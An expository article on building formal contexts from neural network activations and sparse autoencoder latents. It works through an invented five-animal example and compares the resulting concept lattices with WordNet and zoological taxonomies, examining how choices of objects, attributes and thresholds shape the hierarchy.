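# Building formal contexts from neural network activations and comparing the resulting concept lattices with human taxonomies

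## Formal contexts, concept lattices and taxonomies

People sort things into nested categories, such as sparrows under birds and birds under animals, and have recorded these hierarchies in biological classifications and machine-readable dictionaries. A trained neural network has no written hierarchy, but formal concept analysis, a branch of lattice theory, can extract one from the network's activations, the internal numbers that change from input to input. The method starts from a yes/no table with inputs as rows and the network's internal features as columns. From this table it derives every category that the columns can pick out and which categories contain which others. Researchers can then compare the result with a hierarchy that people made, to see whether the network's categories nest as human categories do.

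### Activations, latents and WordNet

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through layers of simple units. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Units in the layers between input and output are called hidden units, and the activations of one layer form a vector that represents the input at that point in the computation.

Single units are often hard to interpret. One unit may be active for several unrelated kinds of input, and several units may share the response to one kind. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as meant to ease this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active elements, or latents, out of many. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a weight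 matrix and adds constants, giving one score per latent. There are usually more latents than entries in x. An activation function sets most of the scores to zero, and a decoder uses the resulting sparse vector a to compute x̂, an approximation of x.

Zhang and colleagues use two autoencoder designs. In a ReLU autoencoder, every latent with a positive score is active. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a λ-weighted penalty on total activity. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the k latents with the highest scores are active, so a latent with a positive score can be inactive. Its training needs no penalty term. For both designs, L0 is the mean number of active latents per input.

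Training does not assign meanings to latents, so people interpret them afterwards, usually by looking for what the inputs that activate a latent most strongly have in common. These interpretations need not match an existing list of categories. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of bird pictures, where "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all share a single latent for "yellow", while other latents represent the body part.

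Researchers interpret a latent through a set of examples, so Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. They treat human concepts the same way, so that "bird" becomes the set of all inputs that show a bird. Philosophers have held richer views, such as the Platonic one, on which a concept exists apart from its instances. But the simpler definition makes a network's categories easy to compare with a person's, because both are sets of inputs.

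WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, is the most important human taxonomy for this kind of comparison. It groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each express one meaning (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Each noun synset links to its hypernym, the more general synset above it. For example, sugar maple links to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. The relation is transitive, so a sugar maple is also a plant. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, count 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0, all under the root "entity". WordNet's successor, Open English Wordnet, is published yearly; the 2025 edition, released on 31 December 2025, moved proper nouns into a separate resource. A taxonomic class is the set of objects under a node of such a hierarchy.

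### Formal contexts and formal concepts

Formal concept analysis dates from 1982, when Rudolf Wille, in *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, tried to reconnect lattice theory with its potential users by interpreting it "as concretely as possible". Bernhard Ganter and Wille's textbook *Formal Concept Analysis* (1999) sets out the full theory. The definitions below follow Wille's short restatement in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* (2005).

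A formal context (G, M, I) combines a collection of objects, the set G, with a collection of attributes, the set M. Its third part, the relation I, specifies which objects have which attributes. The letters G and M come from the German *Gegenstände* (objects) and *Merkmale* (attributes). A formal context can be written as a table with a row for each object, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever an object has an attribute.

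Suppose we show pictures of five animals to a network with four hidden units, u1 to u4. The activations are invented. A cross in the table marks each activation above 0.5, the threshold for counting a unit as active. A different threshold could give a different table.

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 × | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| cat | 0.8 × | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 × |
| bat | 0.6 × | 0.7 × | 0.2 | 0.3 |
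| sparrow | 0.1 | 0.9 × | 0.8 × | 0.1 |
| eagle | 0.1 | 0.8 × | 0.7 × | 0.9 × |

The crosses make up the formal context, and we no longer need the numbers. A cat at 0.7 and an eagle at 0.9 both have the attribute "u4 is active", with no difference in degree. Each column gives the set of animals for which that unit is active: u1 is {dog, cat, bat}, u2 is {bat, sparrow, eagle}, u3 is {sparrow, eagle} and u4 is {cat, eagle}.

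Two derivation operators lead back and forth between rows and columns. Both have the same notation, a prime:

- For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that all objects in A share.
- For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have all attributes in B.

{cat, bat}′ = {u1} because u1 is the only unit active for both animals, and {u2, u4}′ = {eagle} because only the eagle activates both units. An empty set imposes no conditions, so the empty set of attributes gives all five animals and the empty set of animals gives all four units.

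Applying the operators one after the other gives the closure of a set. Starting from {cat, bat}, the first step leads to {u1}, and the second leads back to {dog, cat, bat}. The dog has joined because the table contains no attribute that cats and bats share and dogs lack. Wille lists three laws that hold in every formal context:

- A larger set of objects shares fewer attributes, or at most the same ones: if A₁ ⊆ A₂, then A₁′ ⊇ A₂′.
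- A set always lies inside its own closure: A ⊆ A″.
- A third step adds nothing new: A‴ = A′.

The same laws hold with attributes in place of objects. Both versions follow from a symmetry that Zhang and colleagues state for latents: A ⊆ B′ exactly when B ⊆ A′. Each inclusion means that every object in A has every attribute in B.

A formal concept is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its extent, and the set of attributes B is its intent. These names follow the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its intension, the properties those things share. Each set determines the other. For example, the pair ({sparrow, eagle}, {u2, u3}) is a formal concept. The pair ({sparrow, eagle}, {u3}) is not, because the two birds also share u2, and ({dog, cat}, {u1}) is not, because the bat also has u1. When the rows and columns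 of the table are suitably ordered, a formal concept appears as a solid rectangle of crosses that can't be extended by another row or column.

### The nine concepts of the example

A simple way to find every formal concept in a small table is to intersect its columns in every possible combination. This works because each extent has the form B′ for some set B of attributes, and B′ is the intersection of the columns in B. Four columns allow 16 selections, counting the empty one, but many give the same extent. The sets u3 and u2 ∩ u3 are both {sparrow, eagle}, three selections give {eagle}, and five give the empty set, so there are nine different extents.

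| Extent | Intent | A reader's name for it | Directly above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, bat, sparrow, eagle | none | animals | nothing |
| dog, cat, bat | u1 | mammals | animals |
| bat, sparrow, eagle | u2 | fliers | animals |
| cat, eagle | u4 | hunters | animals |
| sparrow, eagle | u2, u3 | birds | fliers |
| bat | u1, u2 | flying mammals | mammals, fliers |
| cat | u1, u4 | hunting mammals | mammals, hunters |
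| eagle | u2, u3, u4 | hunting birds | birds, hunters |
| none | u1, u2, u3, u4 | (empty) | flying mammals, hunting mammals, hunting birds |

The table includes mammals and birds, although the procedure used no zoological information. It also includes fliers and hunters. The names in the third column are a reader's guesses from the extents, and "hunters" is the least certain, since dogs and many bats also hunt. The table shows only that u4 was active for the cat and the eagle and for no other animal.

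Neither the dog nor the sparrow has a concept of its own. Wille defines the object concept of an object as the smallest concept whose extent contains it. For the dog, this is the whole mammal concept, because the dog activates only u1, which the cat and the bat also activate. The cat has its own concept because it also activates u4.

The concepts form a hierarchy in which (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) when A₁ ⊆ A₂, or equivalently when B₁ ⊇ B₂. Lower concepts have smaller extents and larger intents. Birds lie below fliers because {sparrow, eagle} is a subset of {bat, sparrow, eagle}, and the intent of birds contains one more unit. The hierarchy is a partial order, which *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) defines as a reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive relation that need not rank every pair. Mammals and hunters, for instance, are not ranked relative to each other.

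What makes the order a lattice is that any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept below both, and a join, the smallest concept above both. The Basic Theorem on Concept Lattices, which Wille proved in 1982, gives a formula for each:

- meet: (A₁ ∩ A₂, (B₁ ∪ B₂)″)
- join: ((A₁ ∪ A₂)″, B₁ ∩ B₂)

To find the meet of two concepts, we intersect their extents. Fliers and hunters have only the eagle in common, so their meet is the concept of hunting birds. Their intents together contain u2 and u4, and the closure adds u3, which the eagle also activates. To find the join, we take the union of the extents and then close it, because a union of two extents is often not an extent. The join of the cat's concept and the bat's concept is mammals, which also includes the dog. The join of mammals and birds is the top concept, which contains all five animals.

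The lattice also shows which attributes imply others. One set of attributes implies another when every object that has the first set also has the second. Here u3 implies u2, because each of the five animals that activates the "bird" unit also activates the "flier" unit. The implication might not hold if a sixth animal were added. If a penguin activated u3 but not u2, birds would no longer lie below fliers. The two categories would only partly overlap, since the penguin would belong only to the birds and the bat only to the fliers.

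Obtaining such a hierarchy from a network's activations means nothing by itself, because the Basic Theorem guarantees a lattice for every formal context, including one filled in by coin tosses. Conversely, every complete lattice, meaning one in which any collection of elements has a meet and a join, is isomorphic to the concept lattice of some context. The evidence has to come from which sets are extents and how they relate to one another. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the hierarchy reflects the geometry of the learned activations and need not reflect human meaning.

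Categories can also be unnamed without being alien to people. One of Wille's examples, which involves no network, is a table of 22 English words for bodies of water, from "trickle" to "sea", with eight attributes such as natural, artificial, running and stagnant. One of its concepts has the extent {tarn, lake, pool, sea, lagoon} and the intent {natural, stagnant, constant}. English speakers can understand that category immediately, but they have no everyday word for it.

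### Trees, graphs and lattices

Many human taxonomies are trees. In a tree, every class except the root has exactly one parent, so any two classes either nest or have no members in common. Biological classification works this way, so no animal is both a mammal and a bird.

The bat shows why the lattice in the example is not a tree. It belongs to both the mammals and the fliers, and neither category contains the other. A tree would have to drop one of the categories, or place the bat under only one and leave the other incomplete. The lattice includes the bat in both, so the bat's concept has two parents. The cat's and the eagle's concepts also have two parents each.

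Crossing also affects where a familiar class sits in the lattice. Zoologists place birds and mammals side by side as classes of vertebrates. In the example, mammals lie directly under the top, but birds lie under fliers, a category that the zoological tree lacks. The lattice contains both classes with exactly the right members but arranges them differently, so finding a human category among the extents is a weaker result than finding it in the same position as in the human taxonomy.

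A directed acyclic graph falls between a tree and a lattice. Its nodes may have several parents, but no path of links returns to its starting point. *The Topology of WordNet* (2004) points out that WordNet is such a graph because a synset can inherit from more than one hypernym. For example, *Sample usage for wordnet*, in the documentation for the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, shows "canine" and "domestic animal" as hypernyms of "dog".

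Few noun synsets in WordNet have more than one direct hypernym. Miller wrote that there is "usually only one hypernym", and Koeva and Hristov found more than one for 1,421 noun synsets in version 3.0, less than 2 per cent. But multiple hypernyms also affect the synsets below. For example, "person" is under both "organism" and "causal agent", so every kind of person in WordNet has at least two routes to the root.

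Koeva and Hristov regard the extra links as a flaw. They argue that a class should have one parent and that a second link usually expresses something other than "is a kind of". A spoon, for example, is a kind of cutlery, but it counts as a container because of how people use it. They therefore propose relabelling most of the extra links, most often as "function" or "characteristic". This matters for the comparison with networks, because a taxonomy that follows their rule would exclude categories such as fliers and hunters by design. A concept lattice treats all columns alike, whether they track ancestry, behaviour or colour, so it will normally contain categories that a human taxonomy lacks, even when the two agree on everything else.

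A graph whose nodes have several parents may not be a lattice. If a dictionary lists both "spoon" and "ladle" under "cutlery" and under "container", with no class in between, the pair has two lowest classes above it. Neither is more specific than the other, so spoon and ladle have no join. This cannot happen in a concept lattice, because if cutlery and containers are extents, their intersection is also an extent and supplies the missing node. Adding an empty class at the bottom of a tree makes it a lattice, so formal concept analysis can return a tree-shaped hierarchy when any two attributes in the table apply to nested or disjoint sets of objects.

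A human class can also be missing from the lattice. According to NLTK, the lowest hypernym that dog and cat share in WordNet is "carnivore", and of the five animals, it includes only the dog and the cat. The only unit active for both is u1, which is also active for the bat. The closure of {dog, cat} is therefore the set of all three mammals, so none of the nine concepts corresponds to "carnivore".

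In *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008), Endres and Földiák applied formal concept analysis to recorded neurons, with pictures as objects and cells in the visual cortex of monkeys as attributes. They preferred the method to hierarchical clustering in one respect, which was that it does not impose a tree where the data do not support one. Later work on artificial networks includes Hirth and Hanika's *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022), on the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and a study of sparse autoencoders by Zhang and colleagues.

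## Choosing the objects and the attributes

To turn a network into a formal context, the analyst has to choose which inputs become rows and which internal features become columns, since the network does not determine either choice. The five animals and four units in the example gave nine concepts. Other choices would produce a different lattice from the same activations, and one would produce exactly the zoological tree.

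### Attributes from the network and from people

The simplest attributes are the raw units of a layer. Hirth and Hanika use the last hidden layer, whose activations feed directly into the classifier's output. In the 24 image classifiers they examined on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that layer has between 1,024 and 4,096 units, and each unit becomes a column in the table. Building the table this way requires no second model, which they consider an advantage over methods that rely on autoencoders. But if unrelated kinds of input activate the same unit, its column groups them together.

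The weights between the last hidden layer and the output give a different table, whose rows are the classes the network can output. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the units' activations plus a constant. A class has a unit as an attribute when the weight between them exceeds a threshold. If that threshold is zero, a cross means that a higher activation of the unit raises the score for the class. But a unit with a positive weight for "plum" could still stay below its activation threshold for most pictures of plums. The table therefore shows how the classifier uses its units to tell classes apart, and activations are needed to show which inputs the units respond to.

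When the attributes are sparse autoencoder latents, the columns come from a second network and depend on how it was trained. Zhang and colleagues compared autoencoders with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A wider autoencoder may have several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Because the two are trained separately, the wider one need not have the broad latent as well. Without that latent, the broad category can be missing from the lattice, since formal concept analysis takes intersections of columns but not unions.

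People can also decide on the attributes first and then look for them in the network. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to list properties for each of five WordNet domains, such as "can fly" and "has fur" for animals, and to mark which synsets have them. For each property, it then fits a direction in activation space that separates the synsets with the property from those without it. A good fit shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network groups synsets by that property on its own.

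Attributes supplied from outside can still yield categories without a name, as Wille's bodies of water did. But each of those categories combines listed properties, so a boundary that follows none of them can never appear. Raw units, output weights and latents do not have this limit. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found one latent for forms and translations of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting. The words that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing or deleting, a category that nobody had put into the table. A short verbal rule described the overlap well for only 37 of the 120 pairs of latents they examined, and 6 pairs showed no pattern.

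Researchers can also build the lattice before they train the network. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) derives a lattice from classes and a given set of attributes, then uses different levels of it to supervise successive blocks of a network during training. Finding the same hierarchy in that network afterwards would be evidence that the training worked, but it would not show which categories networks form without such supervision.

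### Single inputs, classes and synsets as objects

Each row can be a single input. Hirth and Hanika used 100,000 ImageNet test images, so "sparrow" would be a set of many rows. For a language model, the input is usually a token, which is a word or piece of a word processed as one unit. A token's activations depend on the text before it, so the object is the token together with that text. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 168,964 tokens after two lines of examples that paired a word with its first letter. Different examples could change some of the crosses.

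The rows can also be whole classes or synsets, which makes the comparison with a taxonomy more direct because both have the same items. But this also puts human categories into the table before the lattice is built, so the lattice can't separate two kinds of bird that share a row label, even if the network does. A class-level table also needs a rule for pooling many instances into one row, unless it is a table of output weights, which already has one row per class.

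Suppose "cat" stands for five pictures instead of one, and we want to know whether the class has the attribute u4 at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows three invented sets of activations and the results of applying three pooling rules to them.

| u4 on five cat pictures | All above 0.5 | At least 70% above 0.5 | Mean above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes (0.74) |
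| 0.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | no | yes (80%) | no (0.48) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | no | no (60%) | yes (0.58) |

A class that passes the "all" rule also passes the other two. A class can pass either of those two without passing the other, because a few strong activations can make the mean high and a single zero can make it low.

The "all" rule fits the theory best. The row of a class C is then C′, the set of attributes that all its instances share in the table of single inputs, and if a set of classes forms an extent, all their instances lie in the corresponding extent of instances. But the rule is fragile, because a single instance that lacks an attribute removes it from the row of the class. If a unit has a 99 per cent chance of being active for each cat picture, independently of the others, it will be active for all of 100 pictures about 37 per cent of the time, and for all of 500 pictures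 less than 1 per cent of the time. Adding pictures can only remove crosses from the row, so a class with more pictures tends to have fewer attributes.

Xiong averages the model's token vectors to get a vector for each synonym, then averages the synonym vectors to get one for each synset, so "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contribute to the same row. Xiong then applies the threshold to the synset vectors. Averaging evens out differences in wording, but the string "bat" has the same vector whether the synset is the animal or the sports equipment.

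The 70 per cent rule comes from Zhang and colleagues, who count a latent as covering a class if it is active on at least 70 per cent of the class's instances. The rule tolerates exceptions, but it can assign a class two attributes even when most of its instances don't have both. Suppose a class has ten pictures, and u1 is active for the first seven and u2 for the last seven. The class gets both attributes, but only four of its pictures activate both units.

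Zhang and colleagues grouped tokens by first letter and, for each of the 26 letters, intersected all the latents that covered it. The intersection contained less than 70 per cent of the letter's tokens in 84 per cent of cases for Top-K autoencoders and 99 per cent for ReLU autoencoders. When they used only the smallest covering latent, the one active on the fewest tokens, the failure rate fell to between 2 and 4 per cent across letters, image classes and sentences from reviews. But using a single latent gives up the combinations that make a concept lattice useful. On synthetic data, where separating a class may require several straight boundaries, the smallest latent more often included another class. A compromise is to start with the smallest latent and add others one at a time, as long as each improves the fit and the intersection still covers the class.

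Some classes end up without any attributes. Zhang and colleagues excluded latents active on more than half of all inputs. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, no remaining latent reached 70 per cent coverage in 39 per cent of cases for ReLU autoencoders and 49 per cent for Top-K autoencoders. An empty row places a class at the top of the lattice, where it looks maximally general, though the row may be empty only because different latents respond to different parts of the class.

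### Adding and dropping columns

Every extent is an intersection of columns, so adding a column N keeps all the old extents and adds the set E ∩ N for every old extent E. Many of these sets will already be extents. At most, the new column doubles the number of extents.

With only u1 and u3 from the example, the extents are the full set, {dog, cat, bat}, {sparrow, eagle} and the empty set. These four concepts form the tree of animals, mammals and birds, plus an empty bottom. Adding u2 brings in the fliers and, by intersection with the mammals, the bat on its own. Adding u4 then brings in the hunters, the cat on its own and the eagle on its own, for a total of nine concepts.

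Dropping u1 from the full table leaves only five extents: all animals, fliers, birds, hunters and the eagle. No combination of the three remaining units picks out the mammals, because the dog activates none of them. The separate concepts for the bat and the cat also disappear, since both depended on u1.

Other columns make no difference to the extents. Suppose the network has a fifth unit that is active for exactly the same animals as u3. The intents that contain u3 now also contain the new unit, but the nine extents and their order stay the same. A unit that is active only for the eagle also leaves the extents unchanged, because {eagle} is already the intersection of the extents of u2 and u4. So does a unit that is active for every animal. The hierarchy therefore doesn't reflect how many units represent a category, and is the same whether the network has one "bird" unit or a thousand identical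 ones.

Removing all such redundant columns leaves the smallest set that produces the lattice. The remaining columns correspond to the meet-irreducible concepts, whose extents are not intersections of larger extents. All four units in the example correspond to such concepts. Hirth and Hanika treat the number of meet-irreducible concepts as a lower bound on how many concepts a network has captured, and the size of the whole lattice as an upper bound.

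A negated column, "this unit is not active", can add extents because intersection alone does not negate a column. "Not u1" adds no new extent, since it gives {sparrow, eagle}, which u3 already supplies. "Not u2" gives {dog, cat}, which matches WordNet's "carnivore" and was missing from the original lattice. With this column, the lattice has ten concepts. The match is weaker than it looks because the new category consists of mammals that don't fly. A horse that activated only u1 would also belong to it.

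Dichotomic scaling adds the negation of every unit, which raises the number of concepts in the example from nine to fifteen. The increase is much larger in trained networks. For five classifiers of fruit and vegetables with 16 units in the last hidden layer, Hirth and Hanika obtained between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts from the units alone, and between 126,487 and 134,100 with the negations. With negations, a concept can also group objects only because none of them activates certain units.

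A column that is active for parts of two separate classes creates a category that crosses both. In the example, u4 is active for one mammal and one bird, so the category of hunters has no place in the zoological tree. The lattice can still separate the cat from the eagle because, of the two, only the cat activates u1 and only the eagle activates u2 and u3. If no other column distinguished the two animals, every extent would contain both or neither. Zhang and colleagues point out, for latents that cover unrelated concepts, that intersections can only recombine the boundaries that the columns already have.

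Whether such a column is a mixture or a single category depends on the human classes we compare it with. Zhang and colleagues describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that is active for both cats and cars. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata interprets it as a detector for a shape that they share. On that reading, the unit represents one visual category that spans separate classes in the taxonomy.

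### Adding and dropping rows

The choice of objects can alter the lattice as much as the choice of attributes. If we remove the bat from the full table, u2 and u3 both become {sparrow, eagle}, so fliers and birds merge into one concept although the network hasn't changed. The remaining mammals are the dog and the cat, so u1 matches "carnivore" exactly. A researcher who left bats out of the pictures would report seven concepts, with mammals and birds side by side under the top concept, and would have no evidence that a category of fliers existed.

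Removing the dog, in contrast, leaves all nine concepts in place and only takes the dog out of their extents. As with columns, a row can be removed without losing a concept if it is an intersection of other rows. Every intent is an intersection of rows, and the dog's row, {u1}, is the intersection of the cat's and the bat's, so it adds no new intent. The bat's row, {u1, u2}, is not an intersection of other rows, so the bat is needed to keep the categories distinct. Unusual cases such as bats and penguins therefore test the hierarchy much better than more pictures of ordinary dogs would.

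Objects with identical rows belong to the same extents. In Hirth and Hanika's fruit networks, thresholding gave "Cherry 1" and "Plum" the same row in one network, and "Apple Red 1" and "Apple Pink Lady" the same row in another. No lattice built from those tables could place the paired fruits in different categories, even though their values differed before thresholding.

### Columns chosen with the taxonomy in view

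A researcher with thousands of columns has good reason to keep only a few, but using the taxonomy to select them is risky. Someone who kept u1 and u3 because they matched mammals and birds would obtain the zoological tree without error, but the agreement would result from the selection.

When there are few objects, a column can easily match a human category by chance. If we fill a column for the five animals by tossing a coin for each, it has a 1 in 32 chance of equaling {dog, cat, bat}. The widest layers that Hirth and Hanika studied have 4,096 units, and among that many random columns we would expect about 128 to match "mammal" exactly and as many to match "bird". With 20 animals, the chance of an exact match falls to about 1 in a million per column, but a looser standard for a match would make chance matches more likely again.

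Testing the selected columns on new objects protects against chance matches. Zhang and colleagues do this when they search for latents that fit a human class. They rank latents by their F1 score for the class and then intersect the best ones. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of the class a latent includes with how few non-members it includes. For the tench, a fish, intersecting latents raised the score on test data from 0.446 with one ReLU latent to 0.768 with five. The latents therefore contain much of the information needed to pick out tench, though someone who had only the latents might not notice tench as a category.

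Adding objects does not reveal omitted attributes. If u1 and u3 reliably detect mammals and birds, they will produce the same clean tree for any number of further animals. The tree is still an incomplete description of the network, because the researcher left out fliers and hunters, which were also in the activations. To learn whether a network's categories nest as human ones do, we have to choose the columns by a rule that doesn't use the taxonomy, such as taking every unit in a layer, and bring in the human classes only after the lattice is finished. Hirth and Hanika follow that order when they interpret their fruit networks, relating the units to colours, shapes and the scientific classification after they have built the table.

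### Three-way tables

Triadic concept analysis extends the method from two dimensions to three. A triadic context has three sets and a relation that marks which triples belong together. A triadic concept replaces the rectangle of crosses with a full box that can't grow in any of its three directions.

*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) builds a three-dimensional table from small networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. The input data give a degree between 0 and 1 for each of a few properties that people can understand. The network receives one number for each minterm, which is a combination of present and absent properties. For degrees of 0.8 and 0.1, the minterm "first property present, second absent" has the value 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU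 units defines a cell of the input space in which the network is linear, so within a cell every minterm has a single weight. Schmitt rescales these weights, rounds them down to whole numbers and writes them in binary. The three dimensions of the table are the cell, the minterm and the bit position.

In Schmitt's example, the weights of four minterms in one cell are −8, 3, 6 and 2, which become 0, 3, 3 and 2, or 00, 11, 11 and 10 in binary. One triadic concept contains the second and third minterms with both bits, and another contains the last three minterms with only the higher bit. Schmitt turns these concepts into logical expressions that approximate the network's decisions. The concepts cannot be compared directly with a taxonomy because their rows are regions of the network's calculation, not animals or words. A three-way table of pictures, units and stages of training would allow that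 comparison, because each concept would include a set of pictures that all activate certain units throughout certain stages.

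## Setting the threshold that turns activations into yes or no

After choosing the rows and columns, the analyst has to decide how large an activation must be to count as a cross. The example so far has used 0.5. With the same five animals and four units, only some thresholds produce a category of mammals.

### The five animals at other thresholds

Raising the threshold can only remove crosses. The table shows the example at thresholds from 0.05, where almost every cell has a cross, to 0.95, where none does. The last three columns show whether three familiar groups are extents.

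| Threshold | Crosses | Concepts | {dog, cat, bat} | {dog, cat} | {sparrow, eagle} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 2 | no | no | no |
| 0.15 | 13 | 6 | yes | no | no |
| 0.25 | 12 | 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.35 | 11 | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.65 | 9 | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.85 | 3 | 5 | no | no | no |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | no | no | no |

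As the threshold increases, the number of concepts rises and then falls, and a category can appear, vanish and return. At 0.35, the dog's u4 activation of 0.4 counts as a cross. The dog and the cat are then the only animals with both u1 and u4, so {dog, cat} is an extent, and it matches the order Carnivora. At 0.5, the dog loses u4 and the category disappears. It returns at 0.65 because the bat's u1 activation of 0.6 no longer counts, which leaves the dog and the cat as the only animals with u1.

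The category also moves as the threshold rises. At 0.35 it lies below the mammals, as Carnivora does in zoology. At 0.65 the lattice no longer has a concept for the mammals, so the category lies directly under the top concept. The bat now has only u2, which it shares with the sparrow and the eagle but with no other mammal. At 0.85 the dog, the sparrow and the eagle each have one attribute that no other animal has, and the lattice contains only the three concepts for these animals and its top and bottom.

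Kauer and Krupka (2014), in *Removing an Incidence from a Formal Context*, explain why removing crosses from a table does not always make its lattice smaller. When a table loses the cross for object x and attribute y, a concept changes only if its extent contains x and its intent contains y. Such a concept has two possible successors. One keeps the whole extent and drops y from the intent, and the other keeps the whole intent and drops x from the extent. Depending on the rest of the table, both, one, or neither of these will be a formal concept.

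Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 removes only one cross, the bat's u3, but increases the number of concepts from six to nine. Three of the original six concepts contain the bat and have u3 in their intents, and their extents are {bat, sparrow, eagle}, {bat, eagle} and {bat}. Each splits in two, with one concept keeping the bat and the other keeping u3. The concepts that keep u3 have the new extents {sparrow, eagle}, {eagle} and the empty set, so removing the cross is what makes the birds a category.

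The next step, from 0.25 to 0.35, removes the bat's u4 and leaves the total at nine, although four concepts change:

- {dog, cat, bat}, which had the intent {u1, u4}, splits into the mammals with u1 and {dog, cat} with both units.
- {dog, cat, bat, eagle} loses the bat.
- {bat} keeps its extent and loses u4 from its intent.
- {bat, eagle} vanishes.

Counting concepts would not reveal any of this. To find out whether a category depends on the threshold, an analyst has to compare its extent across the tables.

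### Dense and sparse tables

The threshold also sets the density of the table, the share of cells that have a cross. Endres and Földiák studied density on its own by simulating random responses of ten neurons to ten pictures. They compared three codes in which each picture activated one neuron (local), two neurons (sparse) or five neurons (dense). Within each code, no two pictures activated the same set of neurons.

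In the local code, no two pictures share a neuron. The lattice has twelve concepts, one for each picture plus the top and the bottom, and no hierarchy among the pictures. In the sparse code, two pictures have about a 36 per cent chance of sharing a neuron, so some pictures are grouped under a common concept. The lattice can have at most 22 concepts: the top, the bottom, one for each picture and one for each neuron. In the dense code, only about one pair in 250 shares no neuron. The sets of shared neurons also overlap with each other, which produces many concepts that are neither the smallest concept of any picture nor the largest of any neuron. The chains from top to bottom are longer, and the pictures' own concepts lie near the bottom, with five neurons in each intent.

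An observer of a dense code has to record many neurons to find out which of its small categories a picture belongs to. A local code needs only one neuron per category but can represent few categories. Endres, Földiák and Priss (2010), in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, consider sparse codes a good compromise, partly because they allow many categories with little interference between items.

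The simulated responses were random, so the extra levels in the dense lattice do not reflect anything about the pictures. A low threshold can therefore make a network's hierarchy look deeper without any change in what the network has learned. Two networks, or two layers of one network, are easier to compare when their tables have about the same density.

### Zero, averages and quantiles

Zero is the obvious threshold for units and latents that output zero when inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses it for sparse autoencoders and calls the set of latents above zero the signature of an activation. The signature of a text is the union of its tokens' signatures, so a latent that activates weakly on a single token becomes an attribute of the whole text.

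For a ReLU latent, a cut at zero is not entirely arbitrary, because training helps to place it. Zhang and colleagues write the score of latent i as ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ. The latent is active when the weighted sum ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ exceeds −bᵢ, so each latent has its own threshold. Raising the cut from zero to t has the same effect as subtracting t from bᵢ.

The inputs that activate a ReLU latent all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and changing the threshold shifts the boundary without rotating it. Each extent consists of the inputs in an intersection of such regions. That intersection is convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it contains the straight line between them. If a bat's activation vector lay on the line between those of a sparrow and an eagle, every extent with both birds would include the bat, whatever the thresholds.

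Other rules compute the threshold from the data. In the example, the mean of all twenty activations (0.465), their median (0.5), and a separate mean for each unit all give the same table as before. Using a separate median for each unit changes the result, because each unit is then active for exactly two animals. The bat loses both of its attributes, u2 and u3 become active for the same animals, and the lattice has seven concepts, with none for the mammals or the fliers.

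The median rule is one case of a quantile rule, which marks the top fraction α of a neuron's activations as 1 and the rest as 0. With α = 0.05, a neuron counts as active on the 5 per cent of inputs that activate it most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), on how to score verbal descriptions of single neurons, uses this rule and usually picks α separately for each scoring metric by trying values on a small validation set of neurons.

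A threshold that gives every column the same number of crosses is reasonable for judging one neuron at a time, but it distorts a hierarchy because no column can lie strictly inside another. A unit for birds and a unit for animals would have equally large extents, and the implication from u3 to u2 would hold only if the two columns were identical. All nesting would have to come from intersections, and at α = 0.05 no category below the top concept could contain more than 5 per cent of the objects.

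*From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) applies a threshold to probabilities instead of activations. A language model trained to fill in blanked-out words gives each pair of object and attribute a probability in several sentence patterns, and the study takes the average or maximum of these. It then rescales the logarithms of the results so that the smallest in the table becomes 0 and the largest 1. A pair gets a cross if its rescaled value exceeds α, which is 0.5 in the study's example.

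At α = 0.5, the cut is the geometric mean of the smallest and largest probabilities in the table. If these are 0.001 and 0.1, a pair needs a probability above 0.01 to get a cross. Adding one object with a single probability of 0.00001 lowers the cut to 0.001 for every pair, so existing rows can gain crosses even though their probabilities haven't changed. Rescaling puts tables from different models on a common scale, but it makes each table's cut depend on its two most extreme values.

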